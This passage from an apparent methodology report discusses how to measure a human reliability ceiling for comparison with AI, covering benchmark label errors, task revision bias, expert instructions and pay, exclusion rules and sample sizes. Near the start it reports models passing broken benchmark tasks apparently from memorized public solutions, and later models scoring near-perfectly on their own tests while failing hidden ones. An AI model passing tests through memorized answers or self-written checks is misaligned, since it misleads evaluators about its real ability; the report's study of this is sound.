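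Models can also pass broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, so if about 30% of its tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably came from tests that check too little, which human reviewers chose as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, whose author audited the whole set, gives a lower figure of 15–24% for broken tasks, possibly because it counts only those made unsolvable by ambiguity or overly narrow tests.

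Other passes may come from memory. SWE-bench's tasks and solutions are public, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks its auditors considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from the project's release notes. A person who had never seen the project would probably fail such a task.

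Faulty tasks can therefore favour the AI. In the example with 2% noise, an AI that had memorized the expected answer to every faulty task would score 97.1%, compared with the engineers' 97.0%, even though it fails sound tasks three times as often as they do. Researchers can use faulty tasks to look for memorization. In the item-response audit, one reward model (a system that scores other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the labels the audit had identified as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%.

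### Benchmarks cleaned to measure reliability

Developers often retire a benchmark once models reach 90–95% and attribute the remaining failures to label noise. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues tested this assumption in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) by cleaning samples from 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

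Cleaning a sample of 300 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K removed 26 and corrected the answer to one. One of the flawed questions described ten cattle stalls and later called them twenty. In SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, cleaning removed 27 of 300 and corrected the answers to three. The average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, but only from 10.1 to 5.2 on GSM8K. About half of the recorded failures on GSM8K were therefore real model errors.

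The GSM8K results also show that the share of flawed questions is a poor measure of how much those flaws lower a score. Vendrow and colleagues found a flaw in 9% of the sample, but accounting for these flaws reduced the average model's error rate only from 3.4% to 1.9%. Models evidently gave the expected answer to many of the flawed questions, perhaps because they guessed what the writer meant or had seen the questions in training.

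The paper tested models available in January 2025, and almost all of them made mistakes on almost every cleaned benchmark. OpenAI's o1 had the lowest average error rate, at 0.75%. Some failures followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first event more than 85% of the time. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it made this mistake 20% of the time. Newer systems may no longer make these errors, but developers would have missed them if they had dismissed every remaining failure as noise.

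When cleaning the benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions that a model had failed, except in one set of image questions, which they relabelled in full. If every model gave the same wrong answer as the key, the mistake stayed in the benchmark, and a person who answered correctly would be marked wrong. Setting a human ceiling therefore also requires inspecting the questions that people fail.

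Vendrow and colleagues did not test people either. They set the standard at a perfect score because they assume a reliable system should always answer a clear, simple question correctly. This is a reasonable goal for a machine, but it doesn't show whether o1, which failed two of the 274 cleaned GSM8K problems, was less reliable than a careful person, who might also get two wrong.

### Separating human errors from task errors

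Researchers who want to measure a ceiling should first run a pilot in which experts attempt the tasks under the same careful conditions as the main study. The experts should also note anything ambiguous and how they interpreted it. Reviewers, called adjudicators here, then decide what caused each failure. The examples below are invented.

| Cause of the failure | Example | What the researchers do |
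|---|---|---|
| Human error | An engineer tests the wrong version of her repair | Keep the task and count the failure |
| Ambiguous wording | The bug report doesn't say whether empty files count as valid, but the tests assume they do | Clarify the report and test new people |
| Faulty scoring | The tests require a function name that the report never gives | Fix the tests and rescore all the saved work |
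| Unresolved | Experts disagree about what the report requires | Report the results with and without the task |

Adjudicators should not know whether a person or an AI did the work. If they know that a respected engineer wrote a rejected repair, they may look harder for a fault in the tests than if an AI had written it. Researchers can remove names and logs, put all the code in the same format, and mix submissions from people and AI systems. Adjudicators may still recognize an AI's work by its comments or unusually long explanations.

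OpenAI's engineers took a similar precaution when they reviewed SWE-bench Pro. They first judged each task from the description, the tests and the maintainers' solution. They saw the automated analysis and the AI's attempts only afterwards, so those could not influence their first opinion. But they were judging tasks that a filter had already flagged, and they were not comparing human work with AI work.

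The adjudicators also need to examine passes, because checking only the failures can never lower a score. Suppose an AI passes 95 of 100 tasks, but the tests wrongly rejected two of its answers and wrongly accepted three. Its true score is 94. If adjudicators re-examine only the failures, they will correct the two wrong rejections and raise the score to 97, which is further from the true score than the original 95.

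Medical researchers call a similar practice discrepant resolution. They run a third test on only the samples where a new diagnostic test disagrees with the reference test, then recalculate the new test's accuracy. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on the problems with this practice. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* takes a better approach, reporting the results of further tests on the disagreements without using them to recalculate the panel's accuracy. In a human-ceiling study, adjudicators could check every failure and a random sample of passes, then use the sample to estimate how many passes were wrong.

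A repair should change as little of the task as possible. In the diagram-tool example, adding the name `get_annotation` to the report would make the task fair, but it would also give away part of the solution. A test that checked the finished diagram would accept any correct solution and leave the task as hard as before.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule to repair Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from many subjects. Outside experts and AI models first checked the questions, and internal reviewers accepted 668 without changes. Two independent teams of experts then proposed repairs to the flawed questions, and each repair had to preserve what the question was meant to test. Internal experts chose between or combined the proposals to produce 1,143 revised questions. Zhai and colleagues could not settle the other 689, so they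 published them as a separate "uncertain" set, with notes on the kind of expertise each one needed.

Correcting an answer key can also introduce errors. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their labels with those from an earlier project that had corrected the same test questions. The two projects disagreed on one question, because an expert on the earlier project had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. A 1% error rate in the answer key would double the apparent failure rate of people who are 99% reliable.

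After the repairs, new people should attempt the tasks. The pilot experts have already seen the tasks and may have discussed what went wrong, so their second attempt would overstate how well people do on unfamiliar tasks. The AI should also attempt every task whose wording has changed.

### Revising tasks until experts exceed 95%

The LessWrong proposal is to keep revising the tasks until experts pass more than about 95% of them. Researchers could reach that target by deleting the tasks experts fail instead of fixing them.

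Suppose there are 1,000 tasks with no faults. Experts have a 98% chance of succeeding on each of 800 tasks and a 58% chance on each of the other 200, so their overall success rate is 90%. An AI has a 95% chance on each task in the first group and an 85% chance on each in the second, so its overall rate is 93%. Researchers ask one expert to attempt every task and delete the ones she fails, then repeat this with a second expert and a third.

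| Rounds of deletion | Tasks left | Hard tasks left | Success rate of a new expert | Success rate of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 90.0% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 900 | 116 | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| 2 | 836 | 67 | 94.8% | 94.2% |
| 3 | 792 | 39 | 96.0% | 94.5% |

After three rounds, a new expert exceeds 95% and the AI has gone from more reliable than the experts to less reliable, although nobody's ability has changed. This happened because the researchers deleted most of the tasks on which the AI had its advantage. Testing new people would not expose the problem, because they do succeed on 96% of the tasks that remain. METR's removal of short tasks that more than one employee had failed could have had a similar but smaller effect.

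Task selection can also bias the comparison against AI more directly. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly creates tasks that models can't do yet but might within a year or two. It tries to make them equally fair to people and models, but acknowledges that selection bias is still possible. A task set built around AI's weaknesses can make people look more reliable relative to AI than they would on ordinary work.

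If careful experts pass only 85% of the tasks, well short of the 95% target, researchers have good reason to look for faults in the tasks. But they should decide in advance how many rounds of review to carry out, rather than search for faults only until the score is high enough. If experts then pass 91% of the tasks that reviewers consider sound, the human ceiling for those tasks is 91%.

Researchers should also write down the grounds for removing a task before they see any results, such as qualified reviewers being unable to agree on what the task requires, or no practical test being able to accept every correct solution. They should review any task that experts fail, but the failure itself should never be a reason to remove it. They should apply the same criteria to tasks that everyone passes, since those can be faulty too.

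A public log should list every task the researchers changed or removed, with the reason and the results it had produced. Epoch AI has published the number of FrontierMath problems it corrected and removed, and has kept the original version available. Errors may go unreported even in published problems. According to the LessWrong discussion *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, FrontierMath's first public example problem contained a nonsensical formula, which apparently nobody had reported to its author until a reader noticed it.

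Publishing scores from before and after the revision shows how much the conclusions depend on it. On the original Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 33.4%. After the revision, they scored 48.2% and 43.3%, so the order stayed the same but the gap shrank from 7.0 points to 4.9. Some of the increase may come from the revision procedure, because Zhai and colleagues used AI models to check answers and suggest repairs. Researchers setting a human ceiling should publish both sets of scores for both people and AI, and separate the effect of repairs from that of removals.

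A held-out set is the best protection against circular selection. Before the pilot, researchers set aside a random part of the tasks, perhaps a third. Reviewers check these for unclear wording and faulty scoring under the same criteria as the rest, but without seeing how any person or AI performed on them. New experts and the AI then attempt both sets. In the deletion example, experts would succeed on 96% of the tasks that survived and 90% of the held-out ones, and the AI would be ahead on the held-out set. This gap would mean either that the revision had changed which tasks were in the set, or that reviewers had missed faults in the held-out tasks that the pilot would have exposed. Researchers could tell which by adjudicating the held-out failures.

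## Instructing, paying and equipping experts to put reliability first

Even with sound tasks and a correct answer key, a study will measure people's ordinary performance rather than their best if they have the usual reasons to stop working. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, compare this with a familiar problem in testing AI. A model can score far below its ability when testers prompt it badly, and so can people when they have too little time, poor tools or no reason to try. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a human baseline that is too low makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In a reliability comparison, it overstates the AI's reliability relative to people.

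Under the standard, developers should report how much time people had and what resources they could use. For full credit, they must also report how they motivated people and how long people actually spent. Researchers who want to measure a human ceiling need to choose these conditions deliberately, along with the wording of the instruction, the stopping rule, preparation, rest, and what people may do when they doubt their work.

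### The instruction and the stopping rule

"Be accurate" is a poor instruction because people interpret it differently. A better one defines success and describes what to do before submitting. The following sample is for engineers who are repairing a bug:

> Your only goal is to submit a repair that passes the hidden tests, which check only the behaviour in the task description. Your speed does not affect your pay or your chance of future work. Before you start, write down what the repair must do and anything ambiguous in the description. Send your questions to the study team, who will answer as the person who reported the bug would. Keep a copy of every version that works. When you think you have finished, stop until the next day. Then reread the whole description, check the repair against each requirement, and run at least one new test. If you find an error, fix it and start the check again.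 Submit after two complete checks in a row have found no errors. You may submit once, and you may not exchange this task for another. Mark the repair "confident" if you think it has more than a 95% chance of passing, and "not confident" otherwise. Honest doubt will not count against you.

| Clause | Behaviour it prevents |
|---|---|
| Speed does not affect pay or future work | Hurrying to impress the researchers |
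| The tests check only the described behaviour | Spending hours guessing at unstated requirements |
| Write down the requirements and ask questions | Testing a repair against a misreading |
| Keep every working version | Breaking a good repair late on, with no way back |
| Stop until the next day | Checking while tired, or seeing what the code should do instead of what it does |
| Two complete checks that find nothing | Stopping because the work feels right |
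| One submission | Using the hidden tests to find errors |
| No exchange of tasks | Leaving a hard task for an easier one |
| "Confident" or "not confident" | Presenting a guess as finished work |

The stopping rule depends on what the checks find, not on how sure the engineer feels, because Panko's students felt far surer than their error rates justified. A simple calculation shows what the rule achieves. Suppose a repair has a 10% chance of containing one error, and each check has a 60% chance of finding it, which was the average detection rate in Panko's spreadsheet experiments. A check that finds nothing is some evidence that the repair is sound. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an error falls to

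(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) = 4.3%

| Checks in a row that found nothing | Chance of error if every error is findable | The same if half of the errors are unfindable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 5.6% |

Two checks are enough for a success rate of about 98% if the engineer is capable of finding every error, but a third check adds almost nothing if she could never find half of them. The sample instructions therefore call for questions at the start and a new test in each check.

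If people are allowed to stop once all the tests they wrote themselves pass, they may stop too soon, as AI systems following a similar rule often did. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked models to build software agents for business tasks such as checking invoices, and to write their own tests along the way. In 65% of 132 builds, the model reached a near-perfect score on its own tests, although scores on the benchmark's hidden tests were much lower. Where builds by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 left room for improvement after the first round, scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on the model's own tests and 3.2 on the hidden ones. Engineers may write better tests than these models did, unless they have misunderstood the task.

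Hinsen describes on his blog an informal experiment that could expose such misunderstandings. Two scientists, or two teams, write programs for the same task from a plain English description, and each side verifies and tests its program as thoroughly as it can before they compare results. If the results differ, at least one program is wrong or the description is ambiguous. For a ceiling that represents one person working alone, researchers should compare results only after both people have submitted, so that neither person's score includes the other's help.

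### Time limits

A time limit can by itself set the ceiling on measured human performance. If 5% of attempts run out of time and unfinished work counts as failure, the measured success rate can't exceed 95%, however good the experts are. The limit should be long enough that almost nobody reaches it.

McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer chooses an eight-hour time limit after a pilot with three experts who do not take part in the main test. A pilot is the right way to choose a limit, but three people are too few to show how long the slowest person in fifty will need. Researchers could set the limit at several times the longest pilot attempt and report how many people reached it.

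Srivastava and colleagues gave people a soft limit of four hours per task, while models working in the benchmark's own software had up to three hours for each build. Similar limits work for comparing what people and models can do in a few hours, but not for measuring a human ceiling, because people may need much longer than a model to reach their best result. On the hardest task, an agent for a bank's customer support, the two human attempts scored 0.09 and 0.21 out of 1, which could reflect either the difficulty of the task or the shortage of time.

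*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) allowed much more time. It measures how well a person or model designs machine-learning experiments and learns from the results, while a separate AI system writes and runs the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, to use within 120 hours. The rules required whoever designed the experiments to keep going until the budget ran out, which prevents the early quitting that METR saw among its contractors.

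Extra time can do harm if people use it to tinker with work that was already correct. In TasteVal, the person or model could mark an earlier submission as the official one, so a failed late experiment did not have to lower the score. The clause about keeping working versions protects engineers in a similar way.

### Pay

Adding hourly pay for checking keeps experts checking for longer than a bonus alone, because it covers most of the cost of continuing. In the stopping model described earlier, an engineer who gave up $100 of other work for every hour of checking would stop at a 5% chance of error if success was worth $1,000. If the study pays her usual rate for that hour, what remains is mainly the tedium. If she counted that as a cost of $20 an hour, the same bonus would keep her checking until the chance of error was 1%, provided that she could find every error.

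In the example by McCaslin and colleagues, experts earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus of $50 for scoring above 60%, $100 for above 70% or $200 for above 80%. The hourly pay is suitable for setting a human ceiling, but the bonus is not, because someone who expects to score 85% earns nothing more by reaching 95% or 99%. This may not matter in a test of dangerous knowledge where experts average 62%, as in the example. For a human ceiling, the bonus has to reward every additional success, such as by paying a separate bonus for each task.

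In the same example, 14 of the 15 experts rated their effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. Effort ratings are useful for spotting people who didn't try, but a person can work hard and still skip the final check. Logs of the tests people ran and the time they spent on the final check are better evidence of how carefully they checked their work.

Paying by the hour also gives people a reason to work slowly. Researchers can limit this by capping paid hours and recording screens. Slow work doesn't distort a measurement of reliability, but it would make the hours a poor measure of how long the task takes. Researchers who also want to calculate time horizons should take task lengths from people who had no reason to work slowly.

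### Tools and questions

The tools experts are allowed to use determine what their results measure, and AI assistants are now the hardest tools to decide on. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code for both experts and models. The comparison therefore isolates judgement about experiments and does not show how reliably the experts would have written the code themselves.

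Srivastava and colleagues let people use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, with Opus 4.8. They compared the results with agents that Opus 4.8 built without human help. Two people other than the task's authors attempted each task.

| Agent to build | Lower human score | Higher human score | Opus 4.8, average of three successful builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checking | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
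| Records of customer calls | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Slide decks | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Questions about customer data | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer support | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The human columns measure people working with Opus 4.8, so the table mainly shows what a person adds to the model. People added a lot on invoices. On slide decks, both people scored lower than the model alone, although the model worked in different software and the average leaves out failed builds. The model averaged 0.54 over the seven tasks, compared with 0.49 for the lower human attempts and 0.66 for the higher ones.

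Banning experts from using AI assistants gives the clearest answer to whether an AI is more reliable than people. But many engineers now use these assistants every day, so a ban takes away part of their normal equipment. An employer deciding whether to let an AI work without an engineer needs to know how reliable engineers are with their assistants. Researchers who can afford to measure experts both with and without assistants should report the two results separately. Those who can afford only one measurement should choose based on the claim they want to test.

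Feedback on the work matters too. In TasteVal, experts and models saw a score on one set of data after each submission, but their final score came from a second, hidden set. Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four tasks without the visible score or a description of how it worked. They measured performance with a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the experts needed to reach a given result divided by the time the model needed. For Claude Opus 5.0, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. No experts attempted this harder version, and the drop was not statistically significant with only four tasks. Still, it suggests that researchers could make people look much better or worse by changing the feedback they get. Engineers repairing a bug should have exactly the tests the project's developers would have.

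People also make good use of the chance to ask questions. In AppSci-Bench, a simulated business user held back details unless asked. People drew out 83% of the relevant requirements, compared with 65% for Opus 5, the best model. In TasteVal, experts and models could ask a separate AI system how the coding was going. All 24 experts asked questions, with a median of 28 each. Models asked questions in only 69% of runs, with a median of four in those runs.

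Asking more questions may not by itself improve the work. Across all the models in AppSci-Bench, builds in which the model drew out more requirements tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.34), but this was mostly because stronger models both asked more and built better. Still, a written benchmark that allows no questions takes away something people evidently use, so its human ceiling may be lower than what the same people would reach at work. To keep conditions fair, the study team should write down every answer and give it to anyone who asks the same question.

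### Preparation and rest

Contractors who first have to learn the code, as METR's did, can fail for reasons unrelated to how careful they are. Studies should pay them to prepare before the measured attempt begins, which reduces this disadvantage.

Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of their 24 experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review. The experts had only a general summary of the problem at this stage, so they could refresh their knowledge without starting on the solution. Because every expert prepared, the results do not show how much the preparation helped.

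For repairs, the equivalent would be a paid day to explore the project's code, plus a few practice bugs from the same project. The engineers should learn whether each practice repair passed and, if it failed, why. This would show them how the hidden tests work and might make them better judges of their own accuracy. No practice bug should share a cause with a bug in the main test.

Practice could also teach specific habits. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its results varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best models they tested, rarely repeated experiments this way. Researchers can ask every participant to follow such a habit, but they must then describe the result as the performance of people trained to do so.

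The TasteVal baseline uses only the best expert attempt on each of its eight tasks. Opus 5.5 exceeded that baseline with a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15–4.37), which is more impressive than beating an average expert. But the other 16 attempts matter just as much for a study of reliability, because they show how often a well-prepared expert falls short.

Less evidence is available on rest, but the research on mind wandering suggests that a tired engineer needs a break more than extra minutes. Under the sample instruction, experts wait overnight before checking their finished work, which a four-hour limit would rule out. Researchers could also record the length of each session to see whether failures cluster at the end of long sessions.

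### Permission to decline

An engineer may want to decline a task because it is outside her field, or because she has worked on it and doesn't trust the result. These cases need different rules.

Before seeing a task, an expert should be able to decline it if she lacks a named skill it requires, such as a programming language. Failures caused by a lack of expertise, like some of those among METR's contractors, are weak evidence of how reliable careful experts are. But if experts could decline after seeing the task, each hard task would go to whoever happened to find it easy. Researchers should assign a declined task to another qualified person at random and publish the number of refusals.

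An engineer who doubts her repair after starting it should submit her best attempt and mark it "not confident". Suppose engineers mark 88 of 100 attempts "confident", and 86 of those pass. Of the 12 marked "not confident", six pass. The success rate, which counts every attempt, is 92%, but it is almost 98% for the confident repairs alone. An employer who can send doubtful repairs to someone else will care about the second figure, but calling it the human ceiling would be misleading without saying that it excludes 12% of the attempts.

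A flat payment for admitting doubt is hard to set well. If success pays $1,000 and an admission of doubt pays a flat $100, an engineer who cares only about money should claim to be confident whenever her chance of success is above 10%. Raising the flat payment to $950 would raise that threshold to 95%, but she could then earn almost the full bonus without finishing the work. The schedule below avoids both problems by still paying her for success after she admits doubt.

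| Term | Payment | Behaviour it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Working time, including questions and checks | $120 an hour, up to the limit | Submitting early to return to other paid work |
| Marked "confident" and passes | $1,000 | Accepting a moderate chance of failure |
| Marked "confident" and fails | Nothing beyond hourly pay | Claiming confidence in order to look competent |
| Marked "not confident" and passes | $990 | Hiding a doubt to protect the bonus |
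| Marked "not confident" and fails | $190 | Concealing a problem that she could not solve |
| Finishing early | Nothing extra | Hurrying |
| Next task | Starts on a fixed date | Giving up on a hard task to begin an easier one |

If q is her chance of success, she expects a bonus of 1,000q when she marks the repair "confident" and 990q + 190(1 − q) when she marks it "not confident". The two are equal when

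10q = 190(1 − q)

which gives q = 95%. Above that, "confident" pays more, and below it "not confident" does. She also has good reason to keep checking after she has decided to admit doubt, because success would still raise her bonus by $800.

The incentive to choose the right label is weak near the threshold. At a 99% chance of success, the right label is worth only $8 more than the wrong one, and at 80% it is worth $30 more. These differences are probably enough for people who have no reason to lie, but they cannot correct overconfidence. An engineer who wrongly believes she has a 99% chance will mark her repair "confident" under any payment schedule. The hourly rate is close to the $119 that Jaffe and Sherburn used to estimate the cost of their experts' time. The bonuses are illustrative, and a pilot should test them.

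### Measuring the effect of the conditions

A careful group that passes 95% of its tasks might have done as well without the special instructions, pay and working conditions. To find out, researchers should also run the tasks under default conditions, with an ordinary instruction, a flat fee and an ordinary deadline, and randomly assign people to the two conditions. If the default group passes 88%, the special conditions added about seven points. The study would also provide a human standard for each condition.

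The AppSci-Bench results show why random assignment is necessary. On six of the seven tasks, the scores of two people working under the same conditions differed by 0.12 to 0.29. If only one person on each task had received the careful instruction, nobody could have separated its effect from the difference between the two people. Letting people choose their condition would be worse, because careful people might prefer the one that pays for checking.

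Researchers should recruit everyone with the same advertisement before assigning them to groups. Otherwise the large bonus might attract better engineers to one group. People from both groups should attempt each task, and the analysis should include everyone who was assigned, because engineers who give up halfway would probably have failed more often than those who stayed. Adjudicators should not know which group a repair came from.

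Having each person work under both conditions would save money, but habits can carry over. An engineer who has spent a week doing two complete checks may keep doing them when they are no longer required, which would shrink the measured difference. If everyone worked under default conditions first, the measured difference would include the effect of practice on the tasks as well as the effect of the instruction. Separate groups avoid both problems but require more people.

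Researchers can learn more from the careful group by saving each engineer's work when she would normally have submitted it, then scoring that version later without telling her the result. If 12 of 100 saved versions fail, and further checking repairs eight of them but breaks one that had passed, the failure rate falls from 12% to 5%. This compares each engineer with herself on the same task, so differences in skill cancel out. Researchers still need a default group, because an engineer who knows she will check her work again later may be less careful the first time.

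Saved versions also show whether the time limit was long enough. Jaffe and Sherburn tracked scores throughout each attempt and found that 43% of runs by Fable 5.1 improved in the last 10 of the 40 computing hours, compared with 21% of runs by GPT-5. If people are still turning failures into passes by checking their work near the end, the time limit was too short to measure their ceiling.

Time records can help explain a disappointing result. If the careful group took no longer than the default group, the instruction and pay probably didn't change how people worked, and the careful group's success rate is not a ceiling. If the careful group took twice as long but passed no more tasks, the remaining failures probably have causes that more checking doesn't fix, such as missing knowledge or an unclear task description.

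This design measures the combined effect of the instructions and the pay. To separate the two, researchers could use four groups, one for each combination of instruction and pay scheme. This would usually not be worth the money, because a comparison with AI only requires measuring how reliable careful people are, regardless of whether the bonus or the instruction made them careful.

### The objection that nobody works like this

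Few engineers earn a $1,000 bonus for one repair or can take as long as they like over it, so a success rate measured under these conditions describes a rare kind of work. For claims about ordinary work, an AI should not have to match that rate, and the default group provides the standard. Researchers could make that group even more realistic by slipping test tasks into people's normal work, as Microsoft did with its transcribers.

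The conditions are less artificial than they look for work with serious consequences. Suppose a faulty repair would cost the payments company $500,000, and careful work reduces the chance of failure from 12% to 5%. The extra care saves an average of $35,000 per repair, so the company would willingly pay for two more days of checking. The bonus gives a contractor a small part of the company's incentive to prevent failures.

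The sample conditions also leave out much of what keeps people reliable at work, so careful maintainers working in their own project might well do better than any group of contractors offered a bonus. Researchers should therefore label the measured ceiling with the people and conditions it came from, and be especially cautious about announcing that AI has passed the most reliable human work.

Cost is a better reason to hesitate. An expert attempt in TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, or about 77 hours at $119 an hour, while an Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282. The 24 expert attempts cost about $219,000 in total. Jaffe and Sherburn note that the model might have done better with a budget as large as the experts'. An employer may sensibly choose a system that is slightly less reliable than careful people but far cheaper. Researchers should report the hours and cost per attempt next to each success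 rate, so that readers can see what the extra reliability costs.

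## Counting failures and deciding how many attempts are needed

A human performance ceiling is the fraction of expert attempts that succeed, so it depends on which attempts researchers count. It is also an estimate, and at success rates above 95% there are so few failures that one more or one fewer can change the conclusion. A study may need hundreds of attempts to support a useful claim.

### Which attempts count

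Imagine that researchers assign 100 repairs to 100 careful engineers, and 86 pass within the rules. Four engineers submit repairs that fail the hidden tests, four give up, and two run out of time. Three turn out not to know a programming language that their repair requires. The last one passes, but uses an AI assistant, which the rules forbid.

| Attempts left out | Passes and attempts counted | Success rate |
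|---|---|---|
| None (the forbidden assistant counts as a failure) | 86 of 100 | 86.0% |
| Rule-breaking | 86 of 99 | 86.9% |
| Rule-breaking and missing skills | 86 of 96 | 89.6% |
| Those, and running out of time | 86 of 94 | 91.5% |
| Those, and giving up | 86 of 90 | 95.6% |

The same 100 attempts put the engineers' success rate well below 95% or just above it, depending on whether the attempts they gave up on or ran out of time on are excluded. Both kinds should count as failures, because people mostly give up or run out of time on tasks that are going badly. Excluding those attempts removes hard tasks from the human score while the AI still has to do them. Each exclusion does have some justification. For example, an engineer who gives up out of boredom hasn't shown that the repair was beyond her, as METR argued about its contractors.

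A missing skill is a better reason for exclusion, if researchers also check for it among the people who passed. If three of the 86 successful engineers didn't know the language either, the fair figure is 83 of 93, or 89.2%. After a technical breakdown, researchers can often make up for the lost time instead of excluding the attempt. In an invented example by McCaslin and colleagues, a participant who has technical difficulties in the first hour gets an extra hour.

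Researchers should write the exclusion rules before they see any results, then publish the success rates for all assigned attempts and for those left after exclusions (86.0% and 89.6% in the example). They should also report how the excluded attempts turned out.

Studies can exclude many of their participants. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) recruited 800 people and kept 628. In the groups with AI assistance, it removed people whose accuracy was below 20%, since they might have misunderstood the task. In a ceiling study, an accuracy cutoff would remove the failures that researchers want to count.

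*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used a safer procedure. The researchers fixed the criteria in advance and, after each batch of recruits, checked only who met them, not how well people had performed. They still excluded 38 of 401 people (9%) in one study and 209 of 551 (38%) in another, where exclusions were most common among people working without AI support. If a ceiling study excluded 9% of attempts and people passed 98% of the rest, the success rate for all attempts could be between 89% and 98%. With 38% excluded, it could be as low as 61%.

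### How many attempts support a claim

If people's true success rate were 95% or lower, 59 independent attempts would all pass less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%). Researchers who see no failures in 59 attempts can therefore claim a success rate of at least 95%, at 95% confidence, which means that researchers using this method would make a false claim at most 5% of the time.

A claim of at least 99% reliability needs 299 attempts without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the same number for showing that an AI produces harmful outputs less than 1% of the time. As a rule of thumb, n attempts with no failures show that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this rule to a limit of one failure in a billion, which would take about three billion flawless runs. People could not make that many attempts,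 so counting their failures can't test them against a requirement like the aviation target mentioned earlier.

One failure raises the number of attempts considerably. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing at most k failures in n attempts is

P(at most k failures) = Σ C(n, i) fⁱ(1 − f)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i attempts fail. To claim that the failure rate is at most f, researchers need this probability to be 5% or less. *Available Guardrails* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to calculating the standard exact upper limit on the failure rate, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, and checking that it is no higher than f.

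| Failures observed | Attempts needed to claim at least 95% | Attempts needed to claim at least 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

Accepting less confidence slightly reduces the number of attempts needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control policies that AI systems learn by trial and error, uses 90% confidence. At that level, claiming a success rate of at least 95% requires 45 attempts with no failures or 77 with one.

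A result of 97 passes in 100 attempts is weaker evidence of high reliability than it looks. The exact 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 91.5% to 99.4%, so the people might fail one time in twelve or less than one time in a hundred. If researchers need only a lower limit, the one-sided 95% bound supports a claim of at least 92%, but not 95%.

A study can also be too small to reliably support a true claim. *Available Guardrails* calculates the chance that a planned sample will support the claim, given the true failure rate. If careful engineers succeed 98% of the time, only 30% of studies with 59 attempts will have no failures, so most studies of that size would fail to show that the engineers exceed 95%. With 234 attempts, researchers can allow up to six failures, and the chance of showing this rises to 81%. Showing a success rate of at least 99% is much harder. If the true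 rate is 99.5%, only 22% of studies with 299 attempts will have no failures, and an 80% chance of supporting the claim takes more than 1,900 attempts.

### Telling two success rates apart

Comparing people with an AI takes more attempts than showing that people exceed a fixed level, because both success rates are uncertain. For success rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of attempts on each side is

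n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a two-sided test that has a 5% false-alarm rate. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing AI test results, uses the same type of approximation.

| Success rates to tell apart | Attempts on each side |
|---|---|
| 80% and 96% | about 60 |
| 90% and 95% | about 430 |
| 95% and 98% | about 590 |
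| 97% and 99% | about 770 |
| 98% and 99% | about 2,300 |

Sixty engineers per group would be enough to distinguish the ordinary group from the careful one in the example at the start of this report. But if researchers compared an AI that succeeds 98% of the time with people who succeed 99% of the time, 100 attempts on each side would detect the difference less than one time in ten. The researchers might then report that the AI had matched the experts, even though its true failure rate was twice theirs.

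Having people and AI systems attempt the same tasks usually makes the comparison more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. If people and AI tend to fail the same tasks, those tasks add less noise to the difference. For example, if half of the people's failures are on tasks that the AI also fails, telling 99% from 98% takes about 1,570 shared tasks instead of 2,300.

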